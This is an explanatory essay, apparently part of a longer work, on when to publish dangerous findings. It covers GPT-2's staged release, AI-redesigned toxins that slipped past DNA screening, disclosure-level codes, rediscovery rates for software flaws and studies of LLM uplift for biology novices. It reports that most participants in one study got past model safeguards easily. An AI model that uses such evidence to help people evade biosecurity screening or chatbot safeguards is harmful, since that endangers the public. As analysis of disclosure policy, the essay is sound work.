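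In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues a piece of text, and said it would not release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger ones and the training data and code.

| Date in 2019 | Version released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| February | Smallest | 124 million |
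| May | Medium | 355 million |
| August | Large | 774 million |
| November | Full | 1.5 billion |

During those nine months, OpenAI gave the larger versions to a few outside research groups. A group at Cornell University surveyed people and found that they rated text from the full version only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full version's text about 95% of the time. By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

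OpenAI's delay was already losing its value when it ended, because other people could build their own versions of the model. In June Connor Leahy, then a student and later Conjecture's infohazard coordinator, announced that he had built one and would release it, but he changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others. In August two graduate students at Brown University released a model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce.

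The staged release of GPT-2 showed that a company could publish a model in steps and use the time to study it. It is much less clear whether the delay prevented harm. Few people may have wanted to misuse GPT-2 anyway, and nine months without obvious misuse of mostly smaller versions is weak evidence about what would have happened if the full model had been released immediately.

### A flaw in DNA screening

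Companies that make DNA to order often check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington used AI to rewrite the genetic code for a known toxin. They sent the rewritten versions to four DNA companies, and nearly all the versions passed screening, according to The Tech (2025). At a workshop that October, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute their paper.

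They treated the problem like a software flaw and worked with screening providers on a fix before publishing. The trade publication GlobalSpec reported that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second test. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint, described the effort in December 2024. *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in October 2025, two years after the workshop.

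The *Science* paper left out the most sensitive data and code, which the authors placed with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that now manages access. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Applicants give their identity, their employer and their reason for wanting the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can open material up if the danger fades, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement.

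This is close to what the American biosecurity board wanted in 2012 and couldn't get. Other researchers can ask to check the work, and the public knows the flaw existed. But the fix protects people only if DNA companies use it, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described most screening as still voluntary and uneven. The remaining 3% also has no fix yet, so some of the material may have to stay restricted for a long time.

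Nobody knows exactly how dangerous the missed sequences were, because they were computer predictions and the proteins might not have worked. Making the proteins to find out would have been a bad idea. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find such a flaw to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard when demonstrating it, and warns that making a dangerous agent could be a crime even when the aim is to improve security.

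### Grading biological data

IBBIS controls the material from one project, but in February 2026 researchers writing in *Science* proposed a system for biological data in general. It has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, modelled on the biosafety levels that require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. A dataset's level would depend on how much it could help somebody build an AI model with dangerous abilities, and the strictest controls would cover the most worrying data about pathogens. Some early evidence suggests that such data affects what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model for biology that anyone can download, deliberately left viruses that infect people out of its training data. When outside researchers trained it further on data about those viruses, it became better at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus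 would escape immunity.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposed something similar for AI tools in biology. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which drew on interviews with more than 20 experts, recommends stricter limits on access to riskier tools, balanced against the need to give researchers everywhere a fair chance to use them.

An emergency would be a hard test of either system. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories around the world needed to know how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. Much of the data on this might have fallen into a restricted level. A week spent checking applications would have mattered little in 2018 but a great deal in February 2020, so any such system needs a fast way to loosen restrictions on data when an outbreak begins.

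### Navaie's code

A system of disclosure levels needs a procedure for deciding which level each result belongs in. Navaie (2026) proposes one in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, as part of a wider code of research standards. Navaie generally wants AI safety researchers to publish more of their evidence, and worries that they could use "infohazard" as an excuse to hide whatever they like. The code has four levels of disclosure, somewhat like Conjecture's three.

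| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The authors publish the code, results and, where the law allows, the data |
| L1 | They publish with dangerous details removed, and record why |
| L2 | They share sensitive material with vetted outsiders who can check the work |
| L3 | They announce that the material exists and why they are holding it back, and release it later |

L1 and L2 concern what people can see and L3 concerns when, so the three don't form a single scale, despite their numbering. A paper could easily need all three, with a redacted version for the public, a full version for reviewers and a later date for releasing the rest.

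Anyone who wants to restrict something has to convince a committee, which normally includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible that is, and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, controlled access or some other measure would reduce the danger
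- which level of disclosure applies
- a date or condition for looking at the decision again

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the level, the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members. Navaie wants names because a person is easier to hold responsible than an institution. Anyone can challenge the decision, and a committee with at least half its members new to the case then reviews it.

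Nobody has yet shown that this procedure leads to good decisions. Navaie's pilot measured ordinary research habits and didn't test the committee, the form or the log. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from zero to 27.8%, so about a quarter of papers in the field might still cite one. Navaie calls the whole code a proposal that still needs validation and suggests comparing groups that adopt it with groups that don't.

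### A flaw in a lock

Suppose an engineer finds that a cheap device can open an electronic lock used on 200,000 front doors. The maker needs two months to write a fix, which each owner then has to install. The engineer, a safety reviewer and an outside lock expert fill in Navaie's form.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Burglars could open one door at a time |
| Plausibility and harm | Copying the method takes modest skill; households would suffer thefts |
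| Ways to reduce the danger | The maker can fix the lock, but only if owners know they need the update |
| Level | L2 for the method, which goes to the maker and two independent testers; L1 for a public warning without the method, once the fix is ready |
| Review | After 12 months, or when fewer than 2,000 locks remain unfixed |

To choose the level, the committee estimates how many break-ins each plan would cause. It guesses that 100,000 vulnerable locks would lead to one break-in a month while the flaw is secret, three after a warning without the method, and 30 after full publication. If owners hear about the flaw, the committee expects all 200,000 locks to be vulnerable for the first two months, 100,000 on average for the next four, and 20,000 after that. If the maker releases the fix without explaining why it matters, the committee assumes nobody will install it.

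| Plan | Break-ins in year one | Break-ins in year two |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything now | 276 | 72 |
| Warn owners when the fix is ready, but withhold the method | 20 | 7 |
| Release the fix quietly and never warn anyone | 24 | 24 |

The warning is the best plan, although in the first year it is only slightly better than silence. The review date shouldn't trigger publication automatically, because releasing the method after a year, with 20,000 locks still vulnerable, would lead to an estimated 72 break-ins in the second year instead of seven. Once only 2,000 vulnerable locks remained, publishing would cause about seven break-ins a year, and other lock makers could learn from the mistake.

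The result depends heavily on a guess about whether a skilled burglar could work out the method from the warning. If one could, the second plan would lead to about 232 break-ins over two years, compared with 48 under silence. So before publishing the warning, the committee should show it to a lock expert who doesn't know about the flaw and see whether the expert can work out the method. If the log entry appears before the fix, it should say "a consumer security product" instead of naming the lock.

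Real owners may be slower than these imaginary ones. In 2022 researchers told dormakaba about flaws in its Saflok hotel locks. By March 2024, when the researchers announced the flaws without the full technical details, hotels had updated or replaced only about 36% of the affected locks.

### Cost and false precision

Three people can spend a day discussing a lock, but a field can't do that for every paper. If it produces 10,000 papers a year and each review takes 20 person-hours, reviewing them all would take 200,000 hours. Checking every paper for 15 minutes and then fully reviewing the riskiest 1% would take 4,500. Partnership on AI recommends a quick route like this for low-risk work, partly because researchers will avoid a process that is too slow. But a quick check will miss dangers nobody has thought of, as Turner missed the significance of his own paper in 1940.

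Careful groups may also lose out to careless ones. A rival can release a similar system while the first group is still building defences, or a conference can reject a paper because its authors won't share their data. Navaie proposes that journals, funders and regulators impose the same requirements on everyone. That would help within a field or a country, but less with a competitor who doesn't depend on any of these institutions.

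Critics also complain that the numbers are invented. Nobody knows how many break-ins a warning would cause, let alone the chance that someone will turn a paper into a weapon. A form full of estimates can make guesses look like measurements, and even careful people get the arithmetic wrong, as Bakerlee and Alexanian did. But someone who refuses to estimate still has to decide, and does so using guesses that nobody else can see. In the lock example, the calculation was most useful for identifying the guess that mattered and a possible way to test it. With a pathogen, there may be no safe way to test the guess, and then the committee should say that its decision rests on judgement.

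### Gatekeepers and leaks

Managed access gives somebody the power to turn people away. During the H5N1 dispute, Wendy Barclay asked who would qualify for access, and that is no easier to decide now. Anyone can claim to be working on defences, so somebody has to check. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that universities and other research institutions vouch for their own staff, much as banks check their customers, while the providers of AI tools for biology screen what the tools produce and watch for suspicious use. This could start quickly because the institutions already know their researchers. But it would favour people at well-known universities over independent researchers and small laboratories, who may have nobody to vouch for them.

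Companies could also abuse the system. Partnership on AI warns that a firm might claim to be acting responsibly when it is protecting its intellectual property. A signed form and a review date would make that harder, because the firm would have to describe a plausible way someone could cause harm.

Managed access makes research more closed when it restricts data that everyone could otherwise have downloaded, but it can make research more open when the owner would otherwise have locked the data away. A memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, EBRC (2026), argues that managed access makes it safe to open biological data held by the American government. A reviewer should therefore ask what would happen to the material without managed access.

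Vetted people sometimes leak information too. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Software makers released fixes together on 8 July, and he asked other experts not to speculate about the details for 30 days. The details became public after 13 days, when an outsider guessed the flaw and a security company that Kaminsky had briefed then posted them, apparently by accident. The secrecy had still mostly served its purpose, because the fixes were available before the leak.

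When there is no fix, the main difficulty is how long the secret must be kept. By Conjecture's formula, 20 people who are each 99% reliable in any year have only a 37% chance of keeping a secret for five years. Those odds may be good enough for a flaw in a lock or in software. For a pathogen with no vaccine, the group would need to be much smaller and to use the time to work on a vaccine.

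## What publication changes for attackers and defenders

People who disagree about publishing a dangerous finding often want the same outcome. They disagree about whether potential attackers would get the finding anyway, and whether publication would help defenders enough to make up for helping attackers.

Whether publishing a finding reduces the damage depends on how likely attackers are to get it anyway and how much it helps defenders. Suppose attackers with the finding would do damage *L* if nobody had a defence. If the author doesn't publish, the attackers still have a chance *q* of getting the finding another way, so the expected damage is *qL*. If the author publishes, the attackers have it for certain, but defenders who read the paper prevent a fraction *f* of the damage, which leaves (1 − *f*)*L*. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if *f* is greater than 1 − *q*.

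If attackers have an 80% chance of getting the finding without publication, publishing is worthwhile only if defenders can then prevent more than 20% of the damage. If the chance is 5%, they need to prevent more than 95%. The threshold is higher if defenders could have prevented some of the damage without the paper. If they would have prevented half of it anyway, the 20% threshold rises to 60%.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

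In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) list the factors that determine numbers like *q* and *f*. They consider only deliberate misuse and only the effect of publication on security. A paper that makes attacks slightly easier could still be worth publishing for its medical or economic benefits.

One of their examples is a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. A researcher who invented a better way to copy voices would have to decide whether to publish it.

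The researcher would first consider what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, which is close to counterfactual availability. Even without publication, fraudsters might invent the method themselves or learn it from other fraudsters. Few criminal gangs employ AI researchers, but one that did could sell the method to the rest.

Another laboratory might also publish the same method soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this possibility and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If five laboratories have the method and each publishes because the others probably will, all five publish, even if all would have preferred that nobody did. The rule works well for laboratories that might agree on a common policy, but poorly when a rival is certain to publish next month, because withholding the method then prevents only a month of misuse. Lewis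 and colleagues' test, based on how soon others would get the information, fits that case better.

Attackers can't use a paper if they never see it, don't understand it, or lack the money, equipment or skills it requires. Defensive research can help attackers too, since a forger can learn what to avoid from a description of how a detector recognises fake voices.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency might invent the voice method without help, and a petty thief might not be able to use it, but publication could give a gang with one good programmer a working tool. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. The basic insight mostly helps other experts, the code helps people who couldn't have written it, and a trained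 model helps people who couldn't afford to train one.

The remaining factors concern defenders. The table applies them to an ordinary software flaw and to the copied voice.

| Factor | Software flaw | Copied voice |
|---|---|---|
| Would defenders know anyway? | Often not, because programs contain many hidden flaws | Probably, because the misuse is obvious |
| Can they use the finding? | Yes, the maker can usually write a fix | Partly, to build detectors |
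| Who else would work on a solution? | The maker's programmers and outside researchers | Banks, phone companies and builders of detectors |
| Is there an effective solution? | Usually, because a fix removes the flaw | Only a partial one, because people rely on voices to recognise each other |
| How hard is it to spread? | Often easy, through automatic updates | Hard, because millions of people would have to change a habit |

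### Why software is a misleading model

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. One of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2 objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that there were dangers but said they were a reason for openness, as in information security.

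These arguments are reasonable for software because makers can often fix a flaw within weeks, and attackers have a fair chance of finding it themselves. Finding a software flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. He said that only giving up master keys would fully prevent the attack, so each building would have had to replace its locks by hand. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed the customs of computer security, where repairs cost much less than replacing locks.

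Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a centrifuge that enriches uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A government can prepare for a nuclear attack without knowing how to make the bomb, as long as it knows roughly how large the explosion would be and what fallout does.

They thought AI research was often closer to the locks than to software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit how they deal with each other. Detection is only a partial answer. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a program that writes fake news, partly to help people detect such text. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, at least until the detector had trained on many of them. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring private calls, and would sometimes flag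 real people. The defenders may also be large technology companies whose many AI researchers could have made the same discovery without the paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their argument is strongest for the AI they had in mind in 2020, which imitated human speech and writing. It applies less well to AI that finds flaws in software, because programmers can fix those flaws.

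### Three physicists and a public library

The claim that attackers would get a finding anyway is hard to test, because after publication nobody can observe what they would have discovered without it. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, observed something similar by asking two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. A third joined the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials were wondering which country would be next to get the bomb.

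The physicists communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give anything away. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. According to the National Security Archive (2025), one physicist recalled a Livermore weapons designer saying their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same scale as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012) described the report as an official study in which the laboratory said there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons.

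That is good evidence that a capable government could design a bomb without stealing secrets, but much weaker evidence about terrorists or amateurs. The three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the Livermore designer suggested not. Nobody built the weapon. The facilities to make its nuclear material would have cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

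The experiment also doesn't show that withholding fission research in 1940 was pointless. The three physicists knew that a bomb was possible and could read a large scientific literature published since 1945. They attributed part of their success to these advantages, which the wartime scientists had lacked. Their success therefore shows how much two decades of publication had revealed, but it is little evidence of what they could have done if nobody had published.

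American officials still withhold the list of public sources the physicists used. Anyone can read the sources, but publishing the list would create an attention hazard.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Data on independent discovery are better for software, because many people search the same programs for flaws and some companies record what they report. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often different parties had reported the same flaw to its maker, including only the more serious flaws.

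| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, a web browser | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox, a web browser | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android, a phone operating system | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

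Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found a much lower rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They studied 207 flaws that a private research group had gathered over 14 years. On average, the public discovered about 5.8% of them in a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, but according to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter lasted at least ten years and another quarter less than 18 months.

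Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in what the two teams measured. Their sample contained whatever serious flaws people reported to software makers. RAND's sample was meant to resemble the arsenal of a sophisticated government, which would choose flaws useful for breaking into computers. RAND also counted only flaws in that private collection that were also discovered publicly, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two parties, including Google's own testing software and an outsider.

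Neither rate is exact. Herr and colleagues could count a rediscovery only if somebody reported it. Few people report a flaw once a fix is public, and criminals have little reason to report one at all. Two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. These gaps make the published rates too low. But some people report the same flaw under several names to collect extra rewards, and researchers follow each other to promising parts of a program, so not every duplicate is an independent discovery.

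An earlier version of the paper also counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated. After other researchers commented on it, the authors checked the records by hand, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. Anyone can download their data and look for more mistakes, but RAND's data is private.

The difference matters to a government that wants to keep flaws secret for its spies to use. If an agency holds 100 flaws for a year, it should expect other people to find about six at RAND's rate and 22 at Android's. RAND's researchers thought that disclosing a flaw might protect the public only modestly, while Herr and colleagues wanted governments to reconsider how much they keep secret. RAND's rate is probably the better guide for governments because its sample was closer to what an agency would hold, though that sample contained far fewer flaws.

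Even the higher rate doesn't justify publishing an unfixed flaw immediately. If attackers made every rediscovery, *q* over one year would be 21.9% for an Android flaw, and publishing would reduce the damage only if defenders prevented more than 78% of it. At RAND's rate, defenders would have to prevent more than 94%. Telling the maker before publishing avoids most of this problem.

But waiting for the fix is also risky. Within three months of the first report, another party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, so a finder who waits 90 days can't assume that the flaw is still secret.

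### What novices can do with public information

Someone who has a scientific paper may still be unable to use it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might change that by explaining papers and answering questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

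In the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked without help on tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. The companies' filters against dangerous biology questions were switched off. The main test was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
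| Success rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual success rate | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The models made no clear difference, but with only nine successes the result is very uncertain. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers calculated that their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

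There were signs of a modest benefit elsewhere. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. However, they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval around the estimate includes no effect. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single language model, perhaps because videos show what careful laboratory work looks like.

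The five successes without AI show that a few novices can complete difficult laboratory tasks with information that is already public. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. They warn against concluding that these people could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

Language models helped much more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, some with language models and some with only the internet. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked through many questions, switching between the two conditions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one long task each.

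Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them. The headline figure, 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, so it slightly overstates the increase. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests the experts took. This doesn't mean the novices had become better biologists, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

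Both studies used models from about the same period. Their results most likely differ because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices can't always tell when a model is wrong or think of the right question to ask. Both results might be different with newer models, so the laboratory trial in particular shouldn't reassure anyone about the AI systems of late 2026.

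Neither study directly tested what happens when a researcher publishes something new, but one result from Zhang and colleagues comes close. AI models gave no advantage on a long virology task, where people without them scored 0.58 and people with them scored 0.53. Everyone doing that task had received the published paper it drew on, and Zhang and colleagues think this may explain the result. If they are right, receiving the right paper can help a novice as much as access to AI. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

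Zhang and colleagues call their paper a potential attention hazard, because readers learn from it that AI can replace some of the expertise they used to need. They also reported that 89.6% of the participants who had access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They published because hiding the evidence would have left governments and AI companies less able to respond, but they gave only overall results and left out instructions that anyone could misuse.

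I think it was right to publish the paper. An AI company that learns its safeguards don't work can strengthen them, and a government can ask it to. An attacker learns that a chatbot is worth trying, but plenty of people would have tried one anyway. The case for publishing would be much weaker if the paper had included the successful conversations.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Software defenders usually have an advantage because they can repair a flaw soon after they hear about it. In 2026, AI systems began finding flaws so quickly that this advantage became doubtful.

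That April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. It gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, according to TechInformed. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing and intended it to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model.

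Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The results to that date show where a backlog was forming.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
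|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Those that turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Those that people confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Reported flaws that had a fix | 75 |

The maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Some told Anthropic they were overwhelmed and asked it to slow down. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws but would have little reason to exaggerate how few had been fixed.

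Anthropic follows the usual convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after reporting it, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. In May many of the reports were still well within the 90 days, so the low number of fixes didn't mean the deadlines had failed. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon and thought it had missed some that maintainers hadn't announced. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load on an already overloaded system.

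Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Suppose a volunteer who needs two weeks for each fix receives ten reports at once and works through them one at a time. The sixth fix is ready on day 84 and the seventh on day 98, so four of the ten miss the 90-day deadline. Publishing those four flaws on schedule would put users at risk without speeding up the fixes.

Longer deadlines would give maintainers more time, but they would also give other people more time to find the same flaws. In May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws rated as serious. Of the Chrome flaws that Herr and colleagues studied, 6.9% were found by other people within a month of the first report. At that rate, other people would find about 57 of the 827 in a month. The number could be much higher once several companies use similar models to search the same code.

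Maintainers need help with repairs more than they need different deadlines. Anthropic said its customers had used another of its models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It thought the speed was mainly because these companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. It also agreed to support an open-source security project that helps maintainers sort through reports. Users still have to install the fixes, which Herr and colleagues note often takes them months.

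Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) describes the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months, and said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. So restricting access could keep this ability from attackers only briefly.

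Restricting the model was still better than releasing it to everyone in April. Anthropic said that nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and defenders could repair the flaws the model could find. But until defenders fix a flaw, attackers who learn of it could use it to break into important software, so the people who hold the list of unfixed flaws have to keep it secret.

### When the fix takes a year

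A fix for a biological threat is very unlikely to be ready in two weeks. Chinese scientists released the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first Western regulators authorised vaccines that December. That was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, yet most of the world's population was still unvaccinated a year after the genome appeared. There is still no vaccine for HIV, decades after scientists identified the virus. Distribution is also slower than for software, because health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time, while a company can update a billion devices overnight.

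Publishing the Covid-19 genome was clearly right, because the virus was already spreading. Keeping the genome secret would not have stopped the spread, and vaccine developers needed it immediately. In the earlier formula, *q* was close to 1, so even a small benefit to defenders was enough to justify publication.

A dangerous virus that exists only in one laboratory's results is almost the opposite case. If nobody else is likely to make it soon, *q* is small. If a vaccine would take a year, *f* is close to zero for most of that year, unless other measures such as masks or isolation work well. Those measures rarely depend on knowing how somebody made the virus.

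Many findings fall between these cases, including those in the H5N1 papers, because the virus was already circulating in birds and might have changed in the same way on its own. Such findings can help a health agency, which is a reason to share the details with it. But the agency can receive them privately, so its needs are only sometimes a reason to publish them.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

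To learn whether attackers would reach a finding without its publication, researchers could run a version of the Nth Country Experiment on a harmless problem. They would choose a result that one laboratory has obtained but not published, and ask several outside teams to reach it from public sources. Some teams would be experts and others novices, and some would have current AI models. The share that succeeded within a year would be a direct estimate of *q* for people of each skill level. Comparing these teams with others who were given the unpublished paper would show how much difference publication makes.

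Such a study would have to be larger than the 2025 laboratory trial. If 6.6% of novices succeed without help and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, they need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A study with easier tasks would need fewer people but would provide less evidence about dangerous work.

For software, governments already have some of the missing evidence. An intelligence agency could count how many of the flaws it kept secret later became public through others' work, and release only the totals. AI companies could search the same programs separately and count how many flaws more than one of their models found. If the models found mostly the same flaws, keeping flaws secret for 90 days would be much riskier than the 2017 figures suggest.

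To learn whether publication helps defenders, researchers need to know when each flaw was reported, when a fix appeared, when users installed it and when attacks began. They could randomly assign minor flaws publication deadlines of 60 or 120 days. If the shorter deadline led to earlier fixes without increasing attacks, that would be a good reason to publish sooner. If fixes arrived at the same time under both deadlines, publishing early would only help attackers.

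Nobody could run that experiment with pathogens. Biologists could instead pick vaccines, drugs and tests that followed a controversial paper, and ask the people who developed them which parts of the paper they had used. Wain-Hobson's challenge to name a single countermeasure that came from making a pathogen more dangerous is a crude version of this approach. A convincing answer would identify a product that its developers couldn't have made, or would have made much later, without the sensitive details. If they needed only the paper's conclusion, the journal could have left out the methods.

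## Who should decide

Even with much better evidence about attackers and defenders, people would still disagree about particular papers, as the American biosecurity board did when it voted 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. Someone therefore needs the authority to make the final decision. Otherwise, when several people could each publish a finding, whoever most favors publishing it decides for everyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

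*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. In a large enough group, somebody is likely to make this mistake without being selfish or unusually careless.

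Their model assumes that everyone wants what is best for the public, that publication has the same value whoever does it, and that anyone can publish without the others' consent. Each person estimates that value with some error and publishes if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and don't lean towards optimism or pessimism.

Suppose the true value *V* is negative, so nobody should publish. If *F*(*d*) is the chance that a person's error is no larger than *d*, then each person wrongly sees a benefit with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *N* people makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for misuse by people who know a dangerous fact. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly seeing a benefit. With four people, the chance that somebody publishes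 is about 50%.

Even if everyone is careful, a harmful release becomes more likely as more people are able to publish it. If each person has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful release for a good one, the chance that somebody publishes is 5% for one person, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

The curse also works in reverse. If a release would be good but any one of ten people can veto it, the same 5% error rate means that the group wrongly suppresses it 40% of the time. Conjecture's rule that every project member had to agree before a private result became public carries this risk. A group can also require approval from more than one member but not all of them.

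| Approvals needed from ten people | Chance of publishing a harmful result | Chance of suppressing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can publish) | 40% | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 9% | Under 0.01% |
| 6 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 9 | Under 0.01% | 9% |
| 10 (anyone can veto) | Under 0.01% | 40% |

Requiring one other person to agree removes most of the danger of a rash release. Requiring a majority looks nearly perfect only because the table assumes that people make mistakes independently. Because nobody can undo a publication, a group may reasonably require more than a majority when the information could cause a catastrophe.

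### When people make the same mistake

Ten researchers in one field have usually read the same papers and may all have missed the same danger. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all ten would make the same decision. The chances of a wrong release and a wrong veto would then each be 5%, whether any one of them could publish alone or all ten had to agree.

A more realistic group falls in between. Suppose half the time all ten rely on the same expert, who is wrong 5% of the time, and otherwise they judge separately. If anyone can publish, the chance of a harmful release falls from 40% to 23%. If six must approve, it rises from almost nothing to 2.5%. Correlated errors therefore make unilateral action less dangerous than the simple formula implies, but they make a vote much less reliable.

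Sharing evidence before deciding can help under either rule, because it can make each judgement more accurate. In the bell-curve model, five people who act separately have a 58% chance of releasing something with a value of −1. If they average their estimates and act on the result, the chance is 1.3%. Averaging brings the same improvement for a good result that any of the five could have vetoed. But it reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If all five start from the same false assumption, discussion may make them more confident of it.

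### Ways to lift the curse

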